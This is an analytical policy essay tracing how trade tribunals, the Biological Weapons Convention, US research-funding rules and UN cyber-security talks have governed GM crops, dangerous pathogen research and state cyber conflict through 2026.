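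The complainants were concerned about developing countries as well as sales in Europe. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued in its submission that Europe's example had encouraged developing countries to restrict modified products and had held back research there. The European Communities (2004), as the EU then called itself at the WTO, filed a written defence on 17 May 2004. Two days later the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food, the first approval in more than five years.

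According to the WTO's (2006) summary of the ruling, the panel found that a general moratorium on approvals had operated in practice from June 1999 until August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. The EU denied that it had ever stopped approvals. No law had created the moratorium, but in June 1999 five governments had announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and the Commission had stopped pushing applications through against their opposition.

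Because the moratorium was a way of running the approval procedure, the panel judged it under the SPS agreement's rule that governments must complete such procedures without undue delay. It found that the EU had breached that rule in general and in 24 of the 27 applications the complainants listed. The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that better legislation was coming. The panel replied that a regulator with incomplete evidence can still refuse an application, attach conditions or approve it for a limited time, and that a procedure might never end if uncertainty excused waiting.

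The panel treated the national bans differently, because governments had made a decision. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had nine bans between them on crops that the EU had already approved, including Austria's ban on MON 810. The panel found that none rested on an adequate risk assessment. The governments' papers listed possible harms without estimating how likely they were.

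The panel also found that the six governments could not rely on the agreement's allowance for provisional measures, which applies only when there is too little scientific evidence for a risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed every one of the crops and kept to their conclusions after reviewing the governments' objections, so the panel reasoned that the evidence was sufficient.

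The EU also asked the panel to read the SPS agreement in light of the Cartagena Protocol. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take into account other rules of international law that apply "between the parties". In its full report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel took "the parties" to mean all members of the WTO. Since many members, including all three complainants, had not joined the Protocol, the panel concluded that it did not have to consider it. It accepted that another treaty might help to explain the ordinary meaning of a word, much as a dictionary does, but did not need such help here.

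Under this reading, hardly any treaty could ever count, because hardly any has the same membership as the WTO. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission, led by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, raised this objection in 2006. The panel could have ruled only that a treaty does not bind complainants that have not joined it.

Outsiders had little effect on the case. A coalition of campaign groups sent GeneWatch UK's *Request for Permission to Submit Information to the Panel*, and five academics, including Sheila Jasanoff, sent an *Amicus Curiae Submission* (2004). The academics pointed to American failures such as StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed but that turned up in taco shells in 2000. The panel accepted the briefs but found it unnecessary to take them into account.

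Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, call the dispute a harder test than any the WTO's tribunals had faced, because the panel had to take a stand on how far science can settle a politically charged question. The panel avoided much of that test by declining to say whether modified crops are safe or whether Europe may require approval before sale. The SPS agreement covers pests and food additives but does not mention modified crops, so the panel stretched it to fit the case, treating a modified plant growing where nobody wants it as a possible pest and an inserted gene as a possible additive. USDA's lawyers had found authority over engineered maize in much the same way.

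The panel overran the usual six-month limit and repeatedly postponed its draft (Wüger 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). It published its final reports on 29 September 2006, and nobody appealed.

### What Europe changed

The EU had resumed import approvals more than two years before the ruling, once its new labelling and tracing rules applied. The Commission has since authorised dozens of modified crops for food and feed. EU governments still rarely reach the majority needed to accept or reject an application, and when they don't, the Commission approves it alone.

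The national bans were harder to lift. The Commission proposed that Austria end its bans, but ministers rejected the proposal in 2005 and again in December 2006, a month after the WTO adopted the ruling. In 2008 Austria allowed imports of MON 810 and another modified maize for food and feed, but kept its bans on planting them. In March 2009 ministers rejected another attempt to end the Austrian and Hungarian planting bans.

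New crops for planting fared no better. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 for EU approval to cultivate an insect-resistant maize called 1507. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In February 2014 nineteen of the 28 governments opposed the maize, too few to reject it under the weighted voting rules, but the Commission still did not authorise it.

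In January 2008, after the EU missed its deadline to comply, the United States asked the WTO for permission to retaliate. The EU disputed the amount, which sent the question to arbitrators, but the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration in February. That month the EU told the WTO's dispute body that technical talks with all three complainants were making good progress (WTO 2008). Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, each in return for regular discussions about biotechnology approvals. USTR lists the American case as pending, and the United States has not retaliated.

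### Mexico's maize

In February 2023 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, banned genetically modified maize from tortillas and the dough used to make them, and told officials to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States, whose largest maize customer is Mexico, challenged this under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), where panel rulings are final, rather than at the WTO. The United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government could stall a WTO ruling indefinitely by appealing.

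USMCA's chapter on sanitary measures incorporates the WTO agreement's definitions and repeats its requirement for a risk assessment. The USMCA panel's *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (20 December 2024) found that Mexico had not based its restrictions on international standards or an adequate risk assessment. Reuters' *US wins Mexico GM corn dispute case* (2024) reported that the United States won all seven of its claims. Mexico had argued that its people eat far more maize than Americans do, and in less processed forms, and that pollen from modified plants threatened its native varieties. It also relied on a treaty clause protecting Indigenous peoples' rights. The panel rejected these defences, but accepted that the concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper risk assessment.

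Mexico had 45 days to respond. On 5 February 2025 its economy ministry declared the disputed provisions void. USTR welcomed the move in *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*, saying it would protect market access. US maize exports to Mexico were worth $5.6 billion in 2024.

The ministry disagreed with the panel but promised to comply, because it considered the dispute system a key part of the treaty. Opportimes, a Mexican business publication, reports that the ministry cited an earlier case on the rules of origin for cars, which Mexico had won. This suggests that the dispute system itself influenced Mexico, since a government that expects to bring cases has reason to obey rulings against it. But the United States had still not complied with the car ruling two years after losing. In the same week that Mexico withdrew its maize rules, President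 Trump paused a threatened tariff of 25 per cent on Mexican goods. More than four fifths of Mexico's exports go to the United States, so Mexico might have given way without any panel.

Six weeks later Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of modified maize. The amendment describes the banned techniques as ones that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, wording that closely follows the Cartagena Protocol. It did not immediately affect imports, and a court order had kept commercial planting on hold since 2013, so the change cost American farmers nothing.

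### Synthetic biology in the biodiversity convention

While trade tribunals dealt with maize, the Convention on Biological Diversity took up synthetic biology, at a time when few companies sold the organisms it produces. The convention's parties began gathering information on the subject in 2010 and created an expert group in 2014. In 2016 they accepted a working definition as a useful starting point, according to the convention's own history. The definition describes synthetic biology as a new dimension of "modern biotechnology", the Protocol's term for laboratory techniques that cross natural breeding barriers.

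The Protocol's category of living modified organism also carried over to synthetic biology. A report from the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) records the view that organisms from current synthetic biology and early-stage research are similar to living modified organisms as the Protocol defines them. The category covers only living things, so it excludes vanilla flavouring made by engineered yeast once the yeast has been removed.

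Gene drives are also hard to govern under the Protocol. These engineered sequences pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. The Protocol's main procedure assumes an exporter, a shipment and a government that consents, but a mosquito with a gene drive can fly over a border. In a decision reproduced by InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, the parties called for research and analysis before anyone considers releasing such organisms. In 2024 they welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the organisms' risks.

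Judged by vocabulary, this inheritance is real but modest. The old definition was useful to both camps, so there was no general demand to change it. Cautious governments could claim that existing biosafety rules already applied, and governments with biotechnology industries could claim that no new treaty was necessary.

The more heated argument was over regularly watching for new developments, which delegates call horizon scanning. In 2018 the parties agreed that they needed to do this. Their 2024 conference in Cali did not explicitly continue it, according to the campaign group Third World Network. The conference's decision, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, instead asked for a plan on training and technology transfer. A draft from the Convention shows that by August 2026 delegates had not settled whether to adopt that plan or merely take note of it, whether to call it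 voluntary, or whether to mention horizon scanning. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) noted that several drafts from the meetings it covered went forward with their main disputes unresolved.

By the time their conference in Yerevan, Armenia, closed on 31 October 2026, the parties had adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of living modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). In *Technology and International Institutions*, Rabitz (2023) judges such responses by their scope and by their depth, meaning how precise and binding they are and how much support they have. After sixteen years, the convention's work on synthetic biology has wide scope and little depth.

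### What refusal costs

Europe and Mexico both ended up buying modified grain while keeping most or all of their own fields free of it. WTO rules may partly explain this, because they limit retaliation to the value of the trade that a complainant has lost. A ban on importing maize can cost exporters billions of dollars, while a ban on planting it costs them mainly seed sales, so a government risks much less retaliation by keeping a planting ban.

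Farm interests explain the pattern about as well as tribunal rulings do. European livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans and Mexican ones on imported maize, so they would have lobbied for open ports without any tribunal. The beef hormone dispute helps separate the two explanations, because Europe could do without American beef. The EU lost that case under the same SPS agreement in 1998, and in 1999 the WTO authorized US retaliation worth $116.8 million a year. Europe accepted the tariffs and kept its ban. A losing government that does not need the product can therefore accept the penalty and keep its policy, at least if it is as large as the EU.

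That evidence suggests that handling genetically modified crops through trade institutions determined the consequences of resisting them, but not whether governments resisted. The United States, which used those institutions most actively, also did not get what it wanted. American officials had hoped that a victory would discourage other countries from copying Europe, yet more than 170 parties have joined the Cartagena Protocol.

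Handling these disputes at the WTO had a clearer effect on the reasons governments give for their restrictions. The bans that the WTO panel condemned had all cited health or environmental risk, a claim that a tribunal can test by asking for the risk assessment. The 2015 EU law lets governments cite land use or farm policy instead, and Mexico's constitution now calls maize an element of national identity. European judges and scientists had also been rejecting weak health claims, so the WTO was not the only cause of the change. But a risk assessment cannot disprove a claim about national identity, and the SPS agreement provides no other way to test one.

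## Dangerous pathogens: a weapons treaty and a research funder

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting, whose organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda. From then on, diplomats in Geneva handled weapons, while the American agencies that funded research, led by NIH, handled the safety of experiments with dangerous microbes. The same virus could concern both groups, but they had little to do with each other.

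### A ban without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also bars governments from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It has no list of forbidden organisms, so a vaccine researcher may keep a pathogen that would be illegal in a weapons programme. Because legality depends on purpose, the treaty covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972, but finding a pathogen in a laboratory rarely proves a violation.

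The Convention has no inspectorate because the main powers did not want one, or thought it would not work. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, on which talks were stuck. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme the following year, partly because his advisers saw little military value in it. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and American officials doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons plant from a vaccine factory. The negotiators settled for consultations between governments and a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

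An anthrax outbreak in 1979 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. At least 66 people died near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States suspected a breach of the Convention but could not send anyone to investigate. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

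Members of the Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. By April 2001 its chairman had produced a text of about 210 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and admit investigators when another member suspected a violation. In July the Bush administration rejected the text, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. That December, at a conference to review the treaty, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

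The group worked by consensus, so one government's refusal stopped it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the Geneva meetings, argues that the talks could have continued without this rule, as several delegates wanted at the time. That is right about the procedure, but the other governments could also have negotiated a separate treaty without the United States, as supporters of a landmine ban had done in 1997. They did not try, probably because inspections that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry seemed of little use. American interests explain the collapse at least as well as the consensus rule does.

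In 2006 the Convention's members set up an Implementation Support Unit with a staff of three, which has since grown to four. The unit organises meetings, helps governments to join and matches offers of assistance with requests. It also collects the annual declarations that members have promised to make about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, though only a little over half of members submit them. It has no authority to check the declarations or visit a laboratory.

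The United States had avoided inspections, but it lacked a way to answer accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support. The UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, a 2024 resolution, records that treaty members held a formal consultation but reached no consensus on its outcome. The Security Council then voted down Russia's request for an investigation. Most governments did not believe the charge, but no inspector could publish a finding to settle it.

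### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is also a security treaty and came out of the same Geneva disarmament talks, but its members accepted far more intrusive checks. Its organisation in The Hague has several hundred staff, and its inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, although none has. Giving a problem to a security body therefore does not determine the remedy.

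A ban on chemical weapons is somewhat easier to verify, since armies need them by the tonne and destroying them takes years. Politics had also changed by the final negotiations, as Mikhail Gorbachev's government had accepted foreign inspections in 1987 and Iraq had used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. American chemical companies helped to design the inspections and lobbied for the treaty, partly because it requires members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Pharmaceutical companies had no similar reason to support the biological protocol, and they worried that visiting inspectors would learn their trade secrets.

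The order of events also mattered. Governments that wanted a ban on making chemical weapons had to agree on verification to get one. The ban on biological weapons already existed, so a government that disliked inspections could refuse them without losing it. This is the kind of lock-in Rabitz describes, although here the early rule was a binding treaty.

Voting rules later widened the gap between the chemical and biological treaties. Members of the chemical treaty try for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the treaty organisation's staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Members of the biological treaty have never taken a comparable vote.

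### Trying again, 2022 to 2026

At the end of 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025. Verification was back on the agenda for the first time in 21 years. The group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sought agreement on two new mechanisms, one to review developments in science and technology and the other to organise international cooperation and assistance. The second mattered most to many developing countries, because the Convention promises members an exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

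The group missed its target. CBW Events reported that when the session closed on 12 December 2025, delegates had only reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the text. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. Delegates spent much of the final day on the committee that would oversee assistance. Guthrie noticed that hardly anyone had asked how the mechanism might attract new money, and that many amendments came from diplomats who had clearly never worked on a development project. Arms-control delegations were designing an aid programme because the subject fell under their treaty.

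Disputes over procedure have also limited who can take part. According to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025), members had agreed to meet for three days every year from 2023 to 2026. But Russia blocked the rules of procedure because it objected to the proposed role of observers, and the meetings before December 2025 did little more than approve the next year's calendar.

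After a February session that ended with only a procedural report, the group met again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) gives the support unit's estimate that 93.5 per cent of the draft was by then marked as settled or nearly settled. The group had five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expired. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

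Even a successful outcome would not create inspectors, because delegates were still drafting a list of verification subjects that future discussions might cover. In September 2025 President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. A speech is weak evidence that American interests have changed. But if they have, the Convention still lacks inspectors even though the government that did most to keep them out no longer objects to verification.

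CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes how Meyer based the proposed science mechanism's reporting powers on those of the chemical treaty organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, and how delegates then debated what "consensus" would mean for scientists writing a report.

Some delegates have privately raised the possibility of regime shifting, or moving the issue to another forum. Guthrie suggests the obvious alternative is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which contains no promise of assistance, so nobody would have to balance a science mechanism against an aid mechanism. But the Protocol covers only the use of weapons, so moving there could make it easier to investigate an attack while doing nothing about secret production.

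### Conditions on a grant

American oversight of research developed separately, through the conditions agencies attach to funding, a pattern that began with the NIH Guidelines. In 2011 scientists at two laboratories funded by NIH, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made a bird flu virus able to pass between mammals. Researchers in the field then voluntarily stopped work until early 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. A US federal advisory board asked journals to leave out details of the methods, then withdrew the request after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government required an export licence to publish one of the manuscripts.

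In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to search the projects they funded for "dual-use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy required research institutions to set up their own review committees. It also applied to privately funded work on the listed pathogens and toxins if the institution received federal money for life sciences research.

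In 2017 the White House recommended an extra review for projects likely to produce more dangerous versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. NIH staff helped decide which projects went to this review. They concluded that coronavirus research in Wuhan, which NIH funded through a New York non-profit, did not qualify. Whether or not they were right, NIH was judging work it had chosen to fund. It had been in the same position in 1983, when it approved the frost experiment based on the applicants' own account of the risk.

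Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the next revision to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about those Wuhan studies. The May 2024 policy required special review for more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered. Institutions had a year to prepare, and COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to quickly identify affected projects, including some that had previously been exempt. NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025.

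On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly experiments that make a biological agent more harmful, and called for a new policy within 120 days to replace the existing one. NIH began terminating and suspending projects in June (NIH 2025). The new policy did not come out until 20 July 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, and any life sciences research in countries on an official list of concern. It replaces the old list of agents with a general test of what an experiment could do and how much harm might follow. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. A local committee of at least five experts examines doubtful cases, and a single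 national body, which will include specialists in law enforcement and national security, advises the funder.

Institutions that break the rules can immediately lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration about an experiment could lead to a fraud case.

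Scientists disagreed about the effects. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting work that helps to detect and treat disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said in a report summarised by SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A definition based on risk can cover an unlisted organism, but what it covers depends heavily on who applies it. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the flagged projects as paused while institutions waited for NIH's instructions.

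The US government has rewritten these rules repeatedly in 14 years, while the Convention's text has not changed since 1972. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, argued for such flexibility in Senate testimony, noting that policy rarely moves as fast as science (Wolinetz, 2024). Throughout these revisions, the main remedy has been to withhold money. NIH's early role is one reason, but a simpler one is that a president can attach conditions to grants without asking Congress for a law.

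### Laboratories the grant rules miss

A company that takes no federal money can still do the experiments that the 2026 policy forbids agencies to fund. The policy states that covering such companies would require a new law, and it only encourages them to adopt similar reviews. Universities with federal grants must report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the funding ban does not cover it. In 2022, when NIH questioned a coronavirus experiment at Boston University, the university replied that it had paid for the work itself and so had no duty to tell the agency.

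The rules cover foreign laboratories only if they receive American money. If the United States ends grants to listed countries, it no longer risks paying for a dangerous experiment there, but it also loses the contractual right to ask about such experiments.

Funders can influence some private firms through rules on what grant holders buy. From July 2027, NIH grant holders must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's list. Suppliers that want to sell to publicly funded laboratories therefore have a reason to check their customers.

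Congress has also regulated laboratories regardless of who funds them. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Congress responded with a 2002 law that requires any laboratory holding certain listed agents to register and sets criminal penalties for violations. But the law mainly covers possession of organisms already on the list, so oversight of new and risky experiments is left mostly to the grant policies.

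Even criminal law depends on someone finding the laboratory. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose at a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed private laboratory, where some containers were labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Federal prosecutors charged the laboratory's operator with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to the FDA.

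### Accidents, crops and victims

In Geneva, governments supply the evidence, mainly through their own declarations and whatever their intelligence services will share, while in the American system it comes from scientists who want funding and from colleagues at their institutions. Biosafety committees, which NIH requires, add some outside scrutiny, and since June 2025 NIH has expected them to publish their minutes. NIH (2026) also notes that institutions must report serious accidents within 30 days, and that the public can request the reports under freedom of information law. Arms-control diplomats could learn a good deal from these reports about how laboratories work, but no rule requires anyone to send them to Geneva.

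Neither system, therefore, clearly covers accidents outside American-funded research. In 2019 a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people. The factory was not making weapons, so the Convention offered no remedy, and American grant rules did not apply. Local authorities arranged compensation.

Agriculture receives less attention than human disease, although the Convention covers weapons against animals and plants. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any stronger measures should also cover risks from AI and threats to farming and equipment. NIH's August 2026 draft replacement for its Guidelines would extend oversight to ordinary disease-causing organisms only if they threaten human health, and it would leave out genetically modified plants.

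Only governments can complain under the weapons treaty, so people harmed by a laboratory accident cannot. If an American institution loses its grant, the government keeps the money, and anyone who fell ill has to sue for compensation in an ordinary court and prove where the infection came from.

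## Cyber conflict in the UN's disarmament committee

The UN's disarmament diplomats had no treaty on cyber conflict to start from, as they did with biological weapons. On 23 September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about "information weapons", tools for damaging another country's information systems. He thought their effects could rival those of weapons of mass destruction. He enclosed a draft resolution for the First Committee that asked governments whether they should draw up a legal ban on the most dangerous kinds.

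Negotiators softened resolution 53/70 before the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. They replaced the question about a ban with one about developing "international principles" for the security of networks. The resolution invited governments to submit their views and put the subject on the following year's agenda. This gave the First Committee a continuing mandate, which the General Assembly has renewed ever since.

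### The lone American vote

The United States did not want arms-control talks about networks that American companies had largely built and American forces relied on, and it preferred to discuss the technology in other forums. *Cyber norm emergence at the United Nations* (Maurer, 2011) describes two streams of UN negotiation, a politico-military one on cyber-warfare in the First Committee and an economic one on cybercrime in the Third Committee and the Economic and Social Council. The Second Committee passed resolutions on a "global culture of cybersecurity", which encouraged governments and companies to protect their own systems.

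The same governments sat on all three committees, but they treated cyber conflict as a matter of weapons in the First, crime in the Third and maintenance in the Second. The United States sponsored resolutions in the Second and Third Committees, promoting the two descriptions that implied no limits on its armed forces.

In 2004 fifteen governments each sent an expert to a group chaired by the Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh to study threats and possible responses. The experts disagreed about whether to discuss military uses of the technology, and about whether "information security" covered the content of messages, as Russia thought, or only the networks that carry them. They worked by consensus and produced no report. In 2005 the United States cast the only vote in the General Assembly against Russia's annual resolution, and voted no again in each of the next three years.

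Maurer attributes these votes to a low point in relations between the United States and the UN. He connects the later change with President Obama's attempt to "reset" relations with Russia and with the first major headlines about cyberattacks. In 2010, a second group, which included American, Russian and Chinese experts, agreed on a report, and the United States co-sponsored the resolution for the first time. In 2011, Maurer thought it was too early to tell whether this was a new strategy or a tactical move.

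The First Committee's mandate was much the same in 2005, when the talks failed, as in 2010, when they succeeded, so it cannot explain the difference. A change in American interests explains it better. But because of the mandate, governments already had a place to negotiate and a text to amend when those interests changed.

### Eleven norms

In 2013 a third group of experts concluded that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to what states do with information technology. In 2015 a fourth group, of 20 experts, agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them.

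A norm here is a standard that governments have agreed to expect of one another without making it law. One of the eleven norms is that states should not damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that serves another country's public. Another is that they should not harm the computer emergency teams that help a country recover from attacks, or use their own teams to carry out attacks. The protection for these teams resembles that of medics in war.

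The norm on infrastructure covers only activity that breaches a state's existing obligations under international law, so a government that considers its operation lawful can claim to respect the norm. In December 2015, five months after the experts' report came out, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence, and the EU imposed sanctions on their unit in 2020. The First Committee had no procedure for hearing complaints, so these responses came from national and European authorities.

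### Accusations and contact lists

Foreign ministries supply most of the delegates to the First Committee's cyber talks, and some send defence officials with them. The delegates' main evidence is attribution, a government's statement that another state was behind an attack. Governments usually base such statements partly on intelligence they will not publish. A UN group of governmental experts wrote in 2015 that governments should substantiate their accusations, but nobody at the UN has the job of deciding whether they have.

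Private companies often know more about cyberattacks than the committee does. In 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of intrusions to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai and published its technical evidence. A court could test such a report by questioning Mandiant's analysts, as judges did with the EPA's and NIH's evidence about engineered bacteria. In the disarmament talks, one delegate can cite the report and another can call it propaganda, and the talks continue without settling whether it is right.

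The diplomats chose a remedy from Cold War arms control called confidence-building measures. Rival armies, for example, announced large exercises in advance so that neither would mistake them for an attack. The main cyber version, which opened in May 2024, is a directory of officials whom a foreign government can contact during an incident. Digital Watch's guide to the talks, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, reports that the UN secretariat regularly tests whether the contacts answer and that governments have given the directory very mixed reviews.

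A directory may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between two governments, but it does little for a hospital whose records criminals have locked. Some delegations argued that ransomware and cryptocurrency theft did not belong in these talks because profit-seeking crime is not a threat to international peace. Others got both into the group's reports, and by July 2026 Germany and South Korea were suggesting ransomware as an early topic for practical work. The scope set in 1998 has therefore widened, although it took years.

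Iran, which has trouble buying foreign security products because of sanctions, proposed an additional confidence-building measure that would guarantee every state access to the market for them. Iran was presenting a trade complaint as an arms-control measure. Other delegations kept the proposal off the agreed list and left it for later discussion.

The disarmament setting has had a stranger effect on debate over the laws of war. Most delegations want to clarify how international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in armed conflict, applies to cyber operations. Others refuse to discuss this, arguing that doing so would mean accepting cyberspace as a battlefield and encourage an arms race. That argument fits a committee that exists to prevent new kinds of war, but it also suits any government that does not want limits on its own operations. The final report, which all delegations accepted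 in 2025, leaves out humanitarian law.

### Two rival groups, then a permanent body

A fifth group of experts, now with 25 members, ended its work in 2017 without agreeing on how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber conflict. The next year the General Assembly created two bodies to do nearly the same work. A resolution sponsored by the United States, passed by 138 votes to 12, set up another group of 25 experts. A Russian resolution, passed by 119 votes to 46, set up an open-ended working group that every UN member could join.

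The open group appealed to developing countries that had never had a seat among the experts. Western governments opposed it at first, then joined it to defend what the experts had written. Both groups adopted their reports by consensus in 2021, and the open group's report repeated many of the experts' conclusions. Later that year the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a single resolution.

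These votes show that the consensus rule was a choice. The General Assembly decides by majority, and Russia used a majority to create the forum it wanted. Delegates write the rules inside that forum, where every decision needs consensus, so a government cannot outvote its rivals on the content of the rules.

A second open-ended group met from 2021 to 2025, through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. France, Egypt and about 40 other states had meanwhile proposed a permanent body, partly because Western governments feared that Russia's group would become the only venue. In July 2025 delegates agreed by consensus on a Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed that December in resolution 80/16. The new body's long title combines the title of the Russian resolution of 1998, on "developments" in information technology "in the context of international security", with the American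 phrase "responsible State behaviour". The Russian wording has lasted 28 years, but Russia was there throughout to defend it, so its survival is weak evidence of lock-in.

The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session in July. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) notes that the review can change how the Mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues. The temporary groups spent much of their time arguing about what should replace them. A permanent body ends that argument, but it also removes the closing deadlines that pushed delegates to compromise.

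The Mechanism has spent much of its first year on procedure. Its chair, the Salvadoran ambassador Egriselda López, who also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, wanted to appoint officials to lead two informal groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their defences. Russia, Iran, China and others insisted that members approve the appointments by consensus. Russia also objected to pairing a rich country with a developing one in each group, because rich countries make up less than a fifth of UN members (Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports the exchange). López consulted governments and then appointed officials from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands.

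### Fifty blocked applicants

Under rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, non-governmental organisations must apply for accreditation to attend the plenaries, and a single government can block them. The objecting government need not give reasons, although it may tell the chair the general basis of its objection. The chair can then spend up to three months trying to resolve it. Members agreed to use objections "judiciously".

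In the first round, in spring 2026, 92 organisations applied and governments blocked 50. Hakmeh and Kaspar, whose own organisations were among those blocked, report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026) that Russia alone objected to 43. Several delegations used the same figures in July. The *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, instead counts 43 objections among 70 applicants, and NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that won accreditation, also puts the number of applicants at 70. Some counts may leave out organisations that already had consultative status at the UN. By either count, more than half of the applicants failed to win accreditation.

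The blocked organisations included the EU Institute for Security Studies and a centre for international law at the University of Łódź in Poland. Britain complained that Russia had objected to six organisations that had taken part in the previous open-ended group. López consulted the eight governments that had raised objections, and none changed its position.

The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the July debate, in which Russia explained its refusals. Its delegate said that every organisation it had refused had either made unfounded political attributions of computer attacks or spread propaganda against particular countries, and cited the rule that outsiders should not politicise the discussions. Estonia replied that criticising a state's conduct is not propaganda, and that governments may rebut criticism but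 not silence it with vetoes. Poland denied that the Łódź centre had done either.

Under Russia's reading of the rule, tracing an attack to a government counts as politics. That reading would keep some of the people with the best evidence about attacks out of the plenaries that discuss them, in this round and later ones.

The EU, like Russia, raised objections. It blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions, because of its links to Russia's security service. Estonia read out the reasons, which the EU had already published. Russia's delegate complained in turn about the rejection of Russian applicants and asked members to use objections with care.

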